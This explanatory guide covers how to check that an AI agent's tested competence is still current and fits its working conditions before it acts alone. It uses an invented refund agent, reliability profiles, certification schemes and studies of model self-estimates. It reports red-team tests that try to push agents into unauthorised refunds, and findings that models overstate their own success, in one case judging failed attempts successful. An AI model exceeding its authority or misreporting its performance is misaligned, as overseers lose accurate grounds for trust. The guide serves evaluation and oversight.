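# How to check that an AI agent's claimed competence is current and fits the conditions before letting it act alone

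## What is being checked, and why a past test may not answer it

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions through tools, such as sending messages, changing records or moving money. Most current agents are built around a large language model. Many organisations begin by having a person approve each of an agent's actions before it takes effect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents at the payments company Stripe write more than 1,300 code changes a week that go into use after human review. Review takes time, so someone eventually proposes dropping it. The proposal usually rests on a claim that the agent is good at the job, based on a test it took some time ago. Before agreeing, a reviewer has to work out whether the test result is still evidence about the system now running and the work it would now do.

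In an invented example, a retailer has an agent that decides on refund requests and pays them out. In May the agent got 392 of 400 test cases right. On 12 October the provider replaced the model inside the agent. The retailer wants the agent to handle 2,000 refunds a day unattended in December.

Here, an "unattended" action is one the agent executes autonomously, without a person approving it first. People may still read the logs afterwards or take over the hard cases. In a working draft out for comment, Hsu and colleagues sort autonomy into five tiers, T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a listed hazard. At T4, it acts without approval at the time, software blocks anything outside its bounds, and a person finds out later. The retailer's plan is T3 if the agent passes doubtful refunds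 to staff and T4 if it never does. Both count as autonomous execution.

The system tested was the agent's whole configuration, which is everything that shapes its behaviour: the model version, instructions, tools, permissions, data sources, memory and surrounding software. Hsu and colleagues tie all evidence to a record of the configuration, its accountable owner and the time it was in force, because the same product poses different risks in a read-only sandbox than in live operation, where it can change things. So the retailer has had a different configuration since 12 October, though the agent's name and place on the website may not have changed.

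A competence claim states that a given agent performs a given kind of task to a given standard under given conditions. "The agent is good at refunds" is incomplete because it leaves out the standard and the conditions. The conditions matter because performance can differ between operating regimes. A regime is a set of conditions stable enough that one performance figure describes the agent throughout it. Researchers in finance often separate regimes by rule. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) defines a bull year as one with a return of at least +20%, a bear year as one with a return of −20% or worse, and any year in between as sideways. Shops have no such convention, so only data can show whether an ordinary week in May and the week before Christmas are the same regime for a refund agent.

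### Four questions inside one approval

A manager who approves an agent for unattended work is usually judging four things at once: whether the agent can do the task, whether it has permission, whether it will stay within its instructions, and whether the evidence of its ability is current and fits the conditions it will work in.

An agent can have the ability to do something without having permission, and the reverse. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates an agent's capabilities and reasoning competencies from its authority, and uses a police officer's power of arrest as the example of authority. A strong bystander could hold a thief just as well but would still lack that power. With software, the usual problem is permission without ability. The refund agent's account on the payment system keeps working even if the agent is no longer competent. Permission should also be specific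 to the action. *Delegation Rights* (2026) says that permission to compare product listings should not automatically include permission to pay for a product, and that the standard should be stricter still when an action is irreversible or involves serious money.

An agent that is able and permitted to do a task can still exceed its limits. It might settle a complaint by paying more than the policy allows, and a tester who only checks whether the customer got a refund would count that as a success. *Delegation Rights* therefore calls for certification to cover whether the agent finished the task within its authorised limits and left a record that someone can review. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separately scores the share of tasks on which the agent broke none of a fixed list of constraints, such as bans on exposing personal data and performing destructive operations.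 An agent can do well on task success and badly on this score in the same set of runs. Hsu and colleagues would deny a certificate to any agent that fails a safety floor, however high its average performance. That seems right for money and records, where an average over many harmless cases can hide the few that do damage.

*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same diagnostic system and both report 94% accuracy. Hospital A introduced the system at random across its patients, so it can compare results with and without it. It also logs the cases where clinicians overrule the system, watches for drift and keeps records that an outsider can check. Hospital B let clinicians use the system wherever they found it helpful, and has only the accuracy figure. Only Hospital A can defend its decision to deploy, although the system may be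 working equally well in both. The paper therefore treats confidence as a property of the evidence the decision-maker has, not of the system. The example shows why whether a system works and whether we have grounds to say so need separate answers, but it does not give a reviewer a procedure, because the paper deliberately leaves open how to quantify confidence.

Checking an agent's claim of competence means asking whether the evidence supports it. Account administrators can correctly establish what the agent has permission to do, and can do so in an afternoon, without learning whether the May test still counts.

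### Current and applicable

Evidence has to meet two conditions. It must be current, meaning that it has not expired and that no later change to the system has undermined it. And it must be applicable, meaning that the testers gathered it under conditions that cover those of the proposed action. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, writes a closely related rule as a formula:

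$$\chi_e(t) = \text{Valid}(e,t) \land \text{Applicable}(e, X_t)$$

Here *e* is a piece of evidence, such as a test result, and *t* is the present moment. *X* with its subscript is the state of the system and its surroundings at that moment. The wedge means "and", so evidence counts only if both parts are true. A test run yesterday on the wrong kind of case does not count, and neither does a perfectly chosen set of cases run on a system that no longer exists.

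Shajari draws the boundary slightly differently. His *X* includes the model as well as the environment, so he could treat a replaced model as a loss of applicability. Filing changes to the system under "current" and changes in its surroundings under "applicable" is practical because the reviewer has to look for the first in the system's change log and the second in the description of the test cases. The choice of label doesn't affect the verdict, since the evidence must be both current and applicable.

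Applicability can fail even when the agent has not changed. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose owners evaluated it for autonomous trading under certain assumptions about volatility, liquidity, data quality and order execution. A severe disruption then hits the market, while the agent's model, strategy, tools and credentials stay the same. The old results remain current because they still accurately record what this agent did in calm conditions, but those conditions no longer hold. Shajari would therefore reduce the agent's authority, for instance by limiting it to smaller positions or to recommendations only. He adds that this does not require judging the agent wrong or unsafe in general. It might trade very well through the crash, but nobody has evidence either way. Because the permission was based on evidence, that lack of evidence is enough reason to withdraw it.

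The illustration is hypothetical, and Shajari's own tests show only that his rules run as intended in one simulated trading set-up. But agents that trade real money do exist. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) records 3,505 of them, each trading a user's own cryptocurrency, over 21 days in February and March 2026. *When Valid Signals Fail* (2026) measured the effect of a change of regime by feeding a separate trading program numerical signals from a language model. The signals had real predictive value, and they improved the program's results when market conditions stayed stable but worsened them when macroeconomic shocks moved the market. The experiment used only five training runs, a 120-day window and 21 large American stocks, and it had less than an even chance of detecting a moderate difference in performance. It therefore only hints that the effect is real.

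More often, nobody has tested the agent under other conditions. According to *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), most evaluations of trading agents cover six to twelve months within a single market regime. One system, TradingAgents, had a reported Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) of between 5.60 and 8.21, which is extraordinarily high. The test ran for three months in early 2024, when Apple, Alphabet and Amazon shares were rallying, and following the trend could account for such a figure. The result may be accurate, but it only shows how the system performed during a rally.

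For the refund agent, both conditions are in doubt, for unrelated reasons. The May result may not be current, because the model changed on 12 October. It also may not apply to December, and that would be true even if the provider had left the model alone. Rerunning the same 400 cases on the new model would give the retailer a current result, but would not show whether that result applies to December.

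### What a success rate leaves out

Part of the difficulty is that people speak of competence as one quantity. *The Shape of Agency* (Shepherd, 2021), a philosophical study of action and skill, proposes that skill in a domain varies along three dimensions. Height is the agent's success rate at the domain's goals. Breadth is how well that rate holds up across all of those goals. Depth is the range of circumstances in which the agent maintains good height and breadth. Shepherd gives the example of a tennis player who specialises in clay courts, a partial skill with good height but little depth. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (Conway-Smith, 2026) adds that depth separates a flexible skill from a brittle habit, as when a golfer adjusts the swing to wind and terrain.

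Shepherd also repeats a piece of basketball lore that shows how much depth can matter. It holds that to make 40% of three-point shots in games, which is very good, a player should make 80% when practising alone. The player and the shot are the same, but defenders and a crowd halve the success rate. A scout who had watched only practice would know the practice rate accurately but greatly overestimate how well the player shoots in games.

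A single test score measures height because testers divide successes by trials, pooling every goal and circumstance in the test. Nobody can recover the mixture from the score. The 392 correct refunds might all have been plain returns of unworn clothes, or they might have included damaged goods, missing parcels, gift cards and customers who were lying. The score would be the same either way, and it describes the agent's height only for the mixture in the test. Shepherd gives extra weight to central goals and common circumstances, which suits tennis. A retailer may want to give some weight to rare kinds of refund too, because they can also be the expensive ones.

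An average success rate also hides whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures this with a consistency score, (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successes when the agent repeats the same task many times. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose one agent always gets the same half of its tasks right and the other half wrong, while another gets every task right on half of its attempts. Both average 50%. The first scores 1 for consistency, and its owner can stop giving it the tasks it fails. The second scores 0, and excluding particular tasks wouldn't help because it is equally unreliable on all of them. The paper also includes a robustness score, which comes closer to measuring depth. It divides accuracy under deliberately introduced faults by accuracy under normal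 conditions and caps the result at 1, so an agent that falls from 90% to 72% scores 0.8. However, this score doesn't cover changes in circumstances other than faults, such as a busy December.

Success at one task also may not carry over to a similar one. In the 50-day live trial in *LiveTradeBench* (2025), language-model agents traded in stock markets and prediction markets, and strong performance in one did not generalise to the other. Models with high scores on general-purpose benchmarks did not reliably trade well either.

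### Older forms of the problem

This problem is older than AI agents. In aviation, pilots of larger aircraft need a type rating for that aircraft as well as a licence, and recent-experience rules require them to have flown lately. Engineers of automated vehicles define an operational design domain, which describes the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system should work. A good safety record inside that domain does not show that the system is safe outside it. Hsu and colleagues apply this idea to agents. They add that because an agent can take a far wider range of actions than a car, a claim about its competence must specify the degree of autonomy, the classes of action and the controls around them, as well as the surroundings.

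Banks have the closest precedent because they use software models in changing markets. The Federal Reserve and two other American regulators jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under it, a bank generally validates a model before first use, considers further analysis before extending it beyond its original application, and monitors whether it still performs as products, clients and market conditions change. Someone reviewing an AI agent could follow nearly all of these steps. But the guidance is not binding, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and changing too quickly, and leaves each bank to choose its own controls for them.

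Agents are also harder to keep track of than aircraft. An airliner stays the same type, but a provider can replace an agent's model without any decision by the customer. Hsu and colleagues warn that a deployment can drift out of its bounds this way. Reviewers will find far less research on how long a test result stays valid than on how to run the test. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems by their main concern. It put 105 under behaviour and 14 under temporal validity, which covers whether results hold up as memory, updates and workflows change. One person did the screening, and the counts measure how much researchers have written, not how good it is.

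## What the claim says and who vouches for it

The claim "The agent handles refunds well" is compatible with almost any test result. If the agent got 20 of 400 cases wrong, someone could still say that 95% accuracy counts as "well", or that the 20 cases were unusual. To check the claim, a reviewer needs a version that specifies in advance which results would refute it.

Hsu and colleagues propose a standard form for such claims, the Agent Reliability Profile. They designed it for financial firms, but think other industries could use it if experts in those industries rewrote the part about operating conditions. They list compiling Profiles for real agents as the next step.

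### The parts of a Profile

A Profile covers one deployed agent, *D*. Five components set its scope:

$$S(D) = (T, O, A^+, A^-, C)$$

*T* is the autonomy tier, from T0 to T4. *O* is the operational design domain, which for an agent includes the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the harm a failure could cause. The two *A* terms are the actions the agent may take (plus) and may not take (minus). *C* is the control envelope, the limits people and software place on the agent, such as payment caps, logs and a way to stop it.

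The paper sorts actions into twelve classes, mostly by how hard they are to undo. Reading records is A1, and drafting text for a person is A3. A8 covers limited transactions that can be partly reversed, such as a trade within a cancellation window. A9 is moving funds, which the paper treats as irreversible. Paying a refund looks like A9, but A8 might fit better if the retailer held each payment for an hour so that staff could cancel it. The hold would reduce the harm from wrong decisions without making the agent better at deciding.

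The full Profile adds four things to the scope:

$$P(D) = \{S(D), E, F, V, I\}$$

*E* is the evidence. The Profile marks each item as measured, read from the live settings, taken from a signed document, simply attested to, or lacking evidence. *F* is the set of floors, the minimum conditions the agent must meet. *V* covers validity, with an expiry date and a list of changes that void the Profile sooner. *I* identifies the issuer, the agent and the method, and includes the signatures.

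Hsu and colleagues explain how each part of the scope could prove false. A claim that a person approves every material action (tier T2) fails if approval logs show people accepting proposals by reflex. A domain claim fails if the agent keeps working outside its domain. An action claim fails if the agent's account has permission for anything outside the permitted classes, even if the agent has never used it. A claim about controls fails if the documents describe a control that the running system lacks. An administrator can check permissions and many of the controls without running a trial, by comparing the documents with the live settings.

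The approval-log test doesn't work for the retailer's plan, because at T3 nobody approves individual refunds. The paper's T3 tests examine the handoff to a person by checking whether the agent asked for help at the right moments, how soon someone responded and what information reached them. A T3 claim would therefore be false if the agent paid refunds it should have referred to staff, or referred them to an inbox that nobody read.

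The paper doesn't specify what would disprove the evidence, floors or validity, but a reviewer can. The evidence fails if the test record describes a different system. A single breach disproves a floor that allows no breaches, but it takes many trials to disprove one that sets a maximum error rate. Validity ends on the expiry date or when any change on the list occurs.

### The refund claim written out

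The draft includes two worked Profiles, one for a coding agent and one for an agent that sorts alerts about possible financial crime. Both are at T2 and last a month at most. The coding agent may not merge its own code, and the alert agent may not close a case. The draft also describes a payments agent, which its bank has barred from moving money. None of these examples is a model for a claim that an agent can pay people unattended, so the retailer would have to go further than the paper's own illustrations. Its claim might look like this, with all details invented:

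| Part | What the retailer claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier (*T*) | T3: the agent pays refunds unattended and refers doubtful requests to staff | The agent pays a refund that its rules told it to refer, or staff leave a referral unanswered for over four hours |
| Domain (*O*) | Clothes and shoes from the retailer's own UK website, requests in English, up to 2,000 a day, 1 to 31 December | The agent decides a request about a gift card or another seller's goods |
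| Permitted actions (*A*, plus) | Read orders and messages, write case notes, tell customers the decision, refund up to £150 to the original card | The agent's account has permission to do anything else |
| Prohibited actions (*A*, minus) | Pay a different card, change an address, issue a gift card | The live system accepts any of these from the agent's account |
| Controls (*C*) | Software caps of £150 a refund and £60,000 a day, a log of every action, a stop switch that staff have tried | One of these is missing or switched off |
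| Evidence (*E*) | A dated test of this configuration on cases like December's | The record describes another configuration or other kinds of case |
| Floors (*F*) | The agent decides no more than 3% of requests wrongly and never refunds more than the customer paid | An error rate above 3%, or a single overpayment |
| Validity (*V*) | Until 31 December, or until the model, instructions, tools or limits change | The date passes or one of these changes |
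| Issuer (*I*) | The head of customer service signs for the agent and its configuration | The running agent is not the one in the signed record |

The retailer can't yet fill in the evidence row, because the May test doesn't meet that description.

The 3% floor is the only line about how well the agent decides. A retailer could meet all the others with an agent that stays within its limits but makes poor decisions. At 2,000 requests a day, 3% allows 60 wrong decisions a day, or 1,860 over the month. Hsu and colleagues want institutions to set floors before running any tests, which makes sense here because a retailer that has already seen a 4% error rate will be tempted to accept it. The retailer also has to define "wrong", and it may want separate floors for refusing valid requests, which hurts customers, and paying invalid ones, which costs the shop money.

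In both worked Profiles, the list of what the claim excludes is longer than the claim. The retailer's exclusions might include other countries, trade customers, bank chargebacks and complaints that mention an injury. With a list like this, whoever is on duty when an unusual request arrives doesn't have to guess whether the claim was meant to cover it.

### Who stands behind the claim

The agent itself is the weakest source for a claim about its competence. If a reviewer asks whether it can handle December's refunds, it will answer whether or not it has any basis for doing so. Its explanations of past decisions need similar care. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies agents, wrote a *Response to Consultation* for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response advises the board to treat a model's account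 of its own reasoning as an unverified explanation. A log of what the agent read, which tools it used and what happened next is better evidence.

Skill files and agent cards look official, but the claims in them may be untested. A skill file is a document of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. An agent card is a machine-readable description that an operator publishes so that other software can find the agent and learn what it offers. Someone could write "processes refunds in line with company policy" in either one without running a test. A signature on the card would show who published it, but not that the description is true. A skill file is also part of the agent's configuration, so adding one changes the system that needs testing.

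A vendor's test is real evidence, but the vendor chooses the cases and the set-up and wants to sell the product. According to Hsu and colleagues, a result for a product can contribute to a claim about a deployment but can never replace it. AIUC likewise says that assessing an agent's language model alone can't establish whether the agent has proper controls.

A test by the deployer, here the retailer, can use the right configuration and realistic cases, but the people running it may want the agent to pass, for example because they promised to halve the refund team. An independent assessor has less stake in the result, though its test is useful only if it is competent and has enough access. Its test may also be less realistic. An outside laboratory using its own standard set of refund requests may learn less about how the agent would handle this retailer's December requests than the retailer's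 own staff could.

The Profile's three assurance levels follow the last part of this ranking. At Level 1 (Asserted), the institution compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings and runs no tests. At Level 2 (Validated), it tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3 (Verified), a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests in that environment and signs the report. Hsu and colleagues keep benchmark results separate from these levels. For a benchmark, an assessor runs the agent in a shared environment on hidden scenarios that change over time. The results let institutions compare agents but add no assurance about how an agent behaves in live use.

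Each of the four axes (tier, domain, actions and controls) gets its own level, and the headline level is the lowest of them:

$$L_{headline}(P) = \min\{L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C\}$$

Suppose the retailer pays an outside firm to attack the agent's permissions and payment caps, which earns Level 3 for actions and controls. Its own staff test the handoffs, which earns Level 2 for the tier. Nobody tests the December conditions, so the domain stays at Level 1, and this keeps the headline at Level 1 despite the thorough security audit.

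Level 1 still has some value because it's cheap enough to apply to every agent a company has, and compiling it can expose contradictions, such as a policy that gives the agent read-only access while its credentials let it make changes. Hsu and colleagues consider Levels 1 and 2 most useful for lower-risk agents, which suggests Level 3 for a retailer that lets software pay out money. But they have not yet settled who would qualify as an independent assessor or how to handle assessors' conflicts of interest. A level also describes only how someone gathered the evidence, so an agent with a Level 3 Profile may only just meet its floors.

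### Certificates

A vendor may offer a certificate instead of test results. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes "autonomy certificates", which a third-party body would issue to developers to describe an agent's behavior to other developers and agents. The certificates use five levels of autonomy, defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the operator level, the user makes the plans and the agent helps on request. At the consultant level, the user can comment and ask for changes but may have no way to take over the work directly.

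Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. They note that a highly capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while a less capable one may run alone on simple tasks. An autonomy certificate could therefore support the tier line of the refund claim, but it would not be evidence for the 3% error rate. Their definition of "user" also includes other AI systems, so an agent might be classed at the approver level because a second agent approves its refunds, even though no person sees them beforehand. For the retailer, that is still autonomous execution, so a reviewer should ask who the approver is.

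AIUC-1, by contrast, is already in use. AIUC launched it in 2025 for vendors of AI agents. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser counts more than 50 controls across safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says an assessment begins by defining which agents it will cover, typically starting with those that carry the highest risk. *AIUC-1 Certification*, from Fin, a company that sells a customer-service agent, says the whole process takes roughly 4 to 10 weeks. The certificate is valid for 12 months, and keeping it valid requires technical testing at least every three months. Auditors also review the operational controls once a year, according to a consultancy's listing on AWS. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that it was adding AIUC-1 to its STAR registry.

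The certificate's scope matters most to a buyer. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data flows. He advises buyers to find out which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and warns that a scope as vague as "the agent" usually means the certificate won't cover what the buyer uses. He also recommends asking for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A vendor can satisfy some of the safety and society controls with documents alone.

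Testing every three months can leave a new model untested for weeks. Suppose the vendor had the refund agent tested on 20 September and the next test is due by 20 December. The model changed on 12 October, so the certificate could remain valid for almost ten weeks without a test of the new model. AIUC counts a new model version as a material change that calls for targeted reassessment, so the retailer should ask whether anyone has carried one out.

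The retailer should also check what the tests measure. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists quarterly third-party evaluations of how well the system resists producing harmful or out-of-scope outputs, including bias, deception and high-risk advice. AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board describes an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. AIUC would look for evidence that the agent can use only approved payment tools, that its transactions are limited and that the system records its actions. A tester would then try to make the agent act outside its authority. All of this is useful evidence for the lines on actions and controls, but it wouldn't show how often the agent misjudges an ordinary request about a damaged coat.

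The scheme has conflicts of interest too. As Zeltser describes it, AIUC writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. It also accredits the auditors, and the vendor picks which one to hire. He compares this to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would cost them money, because AIUC would bear losses on the agents it insures. That reply is reasonable to the extent that AIUC carries those losses itself instead of passing them to another insurer. Buyers did have some influence on the standard. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that more than 100 security executives from large companies contributed to it. The tests still have some value, but a reviewer should read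 the report behind the certificate instead of relying on the certificate alone.

### What the agent's own estimate is worth

Asking the agent how likely it is to succeed takes much less work than any of these tests, and the retailer could do it for every refund. If the answers were reliable, the retailer could automatically pay the refunds the agent was confident about and send the rest to staff.

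An agent's estimates of its own success need both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means the stated probabilities match the results, so the agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it gives an 80% chance of success. Discrimination means the agent gives higher estimates to the tasks it gets right than to those it gets wrong.

An agent's confidence estimates can be well calibrated on average without separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose two agents each handle ten refunds and get six right. The first gives every refund a 60% chance of being right. Its estimates are perfectly calibrated on average, but they don't help anyone decide which four refunds to check. The second gives 95% for the six it gets right and 90% for the four it gets wrong. Its average estimate is 93%, so it is overconfident by 33 percentage points, but checking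 every refund with an estimate below 92% would catch all four mistakes.

Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The first agent scores 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and the second scores 1. The Brier score penalises both faults. It is the average squared gap between the estimate and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The first agent gets 0.24 and the second 0.33, even though the second is more useful for finding mistakes.

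Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks. The prompt warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a very costly mistake. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

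In their second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine jobs in a row. The model earned $1 for a correct solution, lost $1 for a wrong one, and saw how its earlier jobs had turned out. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every job would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the jobs it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the offers, and its profits rose. It hadn't become better at telling which tasks it could solve, so it was mainly making better use of the ability it already had. GPT-4.1 went on accepting too many offers and roughly broke even. After repeated failures, all the models still predicted success more than half the time.

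Their choices were nevertheless roughly rational given their estimates. This is a problem for a T3 agent, which is supposed to ask for help when it is uncertain. An overconfident agent may follow that instruction and still ask too rarely, because it underestimates how often it needs help.

In a study by Barkan and colleagues, agents' estimates of their own success did not reliably improve as they gained information during a task, though the researchers had expected them to. Ten models updated their predictions after every step of 499 software repairs. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Only four of the ten were significantly better at the end than at the start at telling successful repairs from failed ones. Models with extra reasoning did no better than those without.

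Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran a similar study on 100 harder software tasks. A second agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, estimated the chance of success at different points. It could read the files but not run the code. After the work was finished, the researchers asked for an estimate in two ways: with an ordinary review, and with an instruction to look for bugs first. The average estimates, in percent, were:

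| Model | Actual success | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | After, ordinary review | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 47 |

Confidence fell during the work by about the same amount on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop mostly didn't reflect growing self-awareness. Claude's estimate three-quarters of the way through was closer to the truth than its estimate at the start, but its AUROC had dropped from 0.62 at the first checkpoint to 0.52. Gemini was an exception, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

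Seeing the finished work didn't help either. Across the three models, AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.64 before the work began and from 0.51 to 0.58 after an ordinary review. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, though AUROC fell for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one case, the chance of success was estimated at 45% before the work, and the right risk was identified. After seeing a tidy solution, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

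Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. But it lowered GPT's estimates for good and bad solutions by nearly the same amount, so GPT was no better at telling them apart. Rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates to fit the known results gave much better calibration. Rescaling requires known results, though, so the retailer would have to test the agent first. It also leaves GPT's ability to tell good solutions from bad ones unchanged, because it keeps the estimates in the same order.

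Asking several models doesn't solve the problem, even when they come from different companies. Before the work began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

A newer study suggests that self-estimates may be more accurate in some stronger models. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a leading model whose weights are public, with two much smaller models on tasks that agents carry out by typing computer commands. Before starting a set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of 89 tasks, the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points. The models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but not by enough.

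Two of the tasks show how unreliable a single estimate can be. On one, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On the other, Qwen3.5-9B predicted only an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts, but when it reviewed those attempts, it judged 31 of them successful.

All these experiments use computing tasks, where automated tests determine whether the agent succeeded. Refund decisions can depend on whether a customer is telling the truth, and agents may be better or worse at estimating their chances on those. The retailer also can't correct its agent's estimate by a standard amount from the literature, because overconfidence before starting ranged from 13 to 77 percentage points in the two 2026 studies, depending on the model and the tasks. To find the right correction for its own agent, the retailer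 would need a set of refunds with known correct answers. It could use those to measure the agent's error rate directly, so the agent's estimate would add nothing to the case for approval.

### Estimates from a model of the task

Some robots can produce a better-founded estimate. In a method called factorized machine self-confidence, the robot plans with an explicit model of its task that specifies the situations it might be in, the actions available, the probability of each result and the value of each outcome. It simulates its plan many times and counts how often the outcome is good enough. Suppose a delivery robot simulates 1,000 trips and reaches the door before its battery runs out in 930 of them. Its estimate is 93%, and an engineer can trace that figure to assumptions about the battery, the distance and the ground.

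The method is "factorized" because it treats the likely outcome separately from other reasons for confidence or doubt. These include whether the robot has understood the task, whether its model matches the world, how good its planning software is and how well it has done on similar tasks. A robot could therefore report a 93% chance of arriving but low confidence in its map.

With dynamic competency self-assessment, the robot also assesses itself during the trip. It compares what it observes with what its model predicted, and recalculates its chances if the difference is too large. For example, if it is using battery twice as fast as expected, it can work out whether it will still arrive and, if not, ask for help before it gets stranded.

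These estimates depend on the model, so a robot whose model leaves out ice will report high confidence on an icy path until something surprising happens. But people can inspect the model and correct it. When a language-model agent reports "93%", there is usually no such calculation to inspect, and the retailer couldn't easily build one because nobody has reliable probabilities for everything a customer might write. The retailer could still borrow the idea of reacting to surprises, by having ordinary software refer a refund to staff whenever the order number is missing or the payment system returns an unexpected reply, however confident the agent is.

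### Using a self-estimate for caution

A poor estimate can still be useful if it only makes the retailer more careful. Referring a refund to staff unnecessarily takes a few minutes, while paying the wrong person may cost the full amount. So the retailer can let a low estimate stop a payment, but should never let a high one override a spending limit or replace a test.

Even this use depends on discrimination. Suppose an agent would get 40 of 2,000 refunds wrong in a day (the figures are invented), and it refers the 200 it is least confident about to staff, who decide them all correctly. If those 200 include half of the mistakes, 20 remain among the 1,800 refunds the agent handles alone, and the error rate falls from 2% to 1.1%. If the agent's confidence is no better than chance at identifying mistakes, the 200 will include only about four of them. About 36 will remain among the 1,800, so the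 error rate will still be 2% after the same amount of staff work.

The retailer can find out which of these it has by running the agent on refunds with known answers and counting how many of its mistakes the agent would have referred. Asking the agent isn't enough to tell. The test could refute the claim "The agent refers at least half of the requests it would get wrong", so the retailer could add that claim to the floors.

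## Whether the tested system is still the one running

The May test can support the retailer's claim only if the system tested is the one that would pay refunds in December. To check, a reviewer lists the configuration the testers used and the one now running, then compares them line by line, marking each line as same, changed or unknown. An unknown line counts as changed until someone finds out. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) takes the same position on AI agents that do engineering work. Not knowing everything a test result depends on is no evidence that nothing has changed, and for riskier work it is a reason to retest more.

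*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) recommends that published studies record the exact model version, the provider, the access route and region, the dates, the instructions, the sampling settings, the reasoning effort (roughly, how long the model works on a problem before answering), the tools, and how the system retrieves and handles information. The record for an agent that moves money also needs to cover permissions, memory and controls. Relying on version labels alone is risky because someone can edit a file without renaming it. Koch therefore ties each result to a digest, a short code that software calculates from a file's contents, so it changes if the contents change.

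For the refund agent, part of the comparison might look like this (all details invented):

| Part | Tested in May | Running now | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dated version from February | Dated version from September | Changed |
| Reasoning effort | High | Whatever the provider sets by default | Unknown |
| Instructions | Version 14 | Version 17 | Changed |
| Tools | Order look-up, payments, messages | The same three | Same |
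| Permissions | Test payment account | Live payment account, capped at £150 a refund | Changed |
| Memory | Emptied after every case | Keeps notes on returning customers | Changed |
| Access route | The provider's own interface | A cloud company's interface | Changed |

A reviewer who asked only about the model would miss four other changes and one unknown. The testers used a test account to avoid paying real people, and a short note can explain why using the live account shouldn't affect the agent's decisions. The memory matters more, because an agent that remembers a customer's last three refunds may decide the fourth differently. The comparison goes out of date as soon as anyone changes something, so Koch would repeat the check immediately before a consequential step takes effect.

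### Why a product name does not identify a system

Someone who relies on a published test may be unable to tell even which model was tested. Iacono audited 40 publications from July 2025 to July 2026 that tested generative AI models. Only seven gave a dated version or something equally precise. The others used names such as "ChatGPT" or "Copilot", which can refer to different systems on different days. The newest model in each publication was a median of 281 days old at publication, and 35 of the 40 publications included a model family that already had a successor. Only three clearly reran any of their tests on a successor.

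Iacono chose the 40 to cover varied subjects and had no second person check the coding, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common these gaps are across the field. They still show why a reviewer shouldn't assume a report's evidence is as recent as the report. Three preprints from 15 July 2026 tested only models that were at least about 455 days old. The results may still be true of those models, but a vendor couldn't use the results to show what its product does today.

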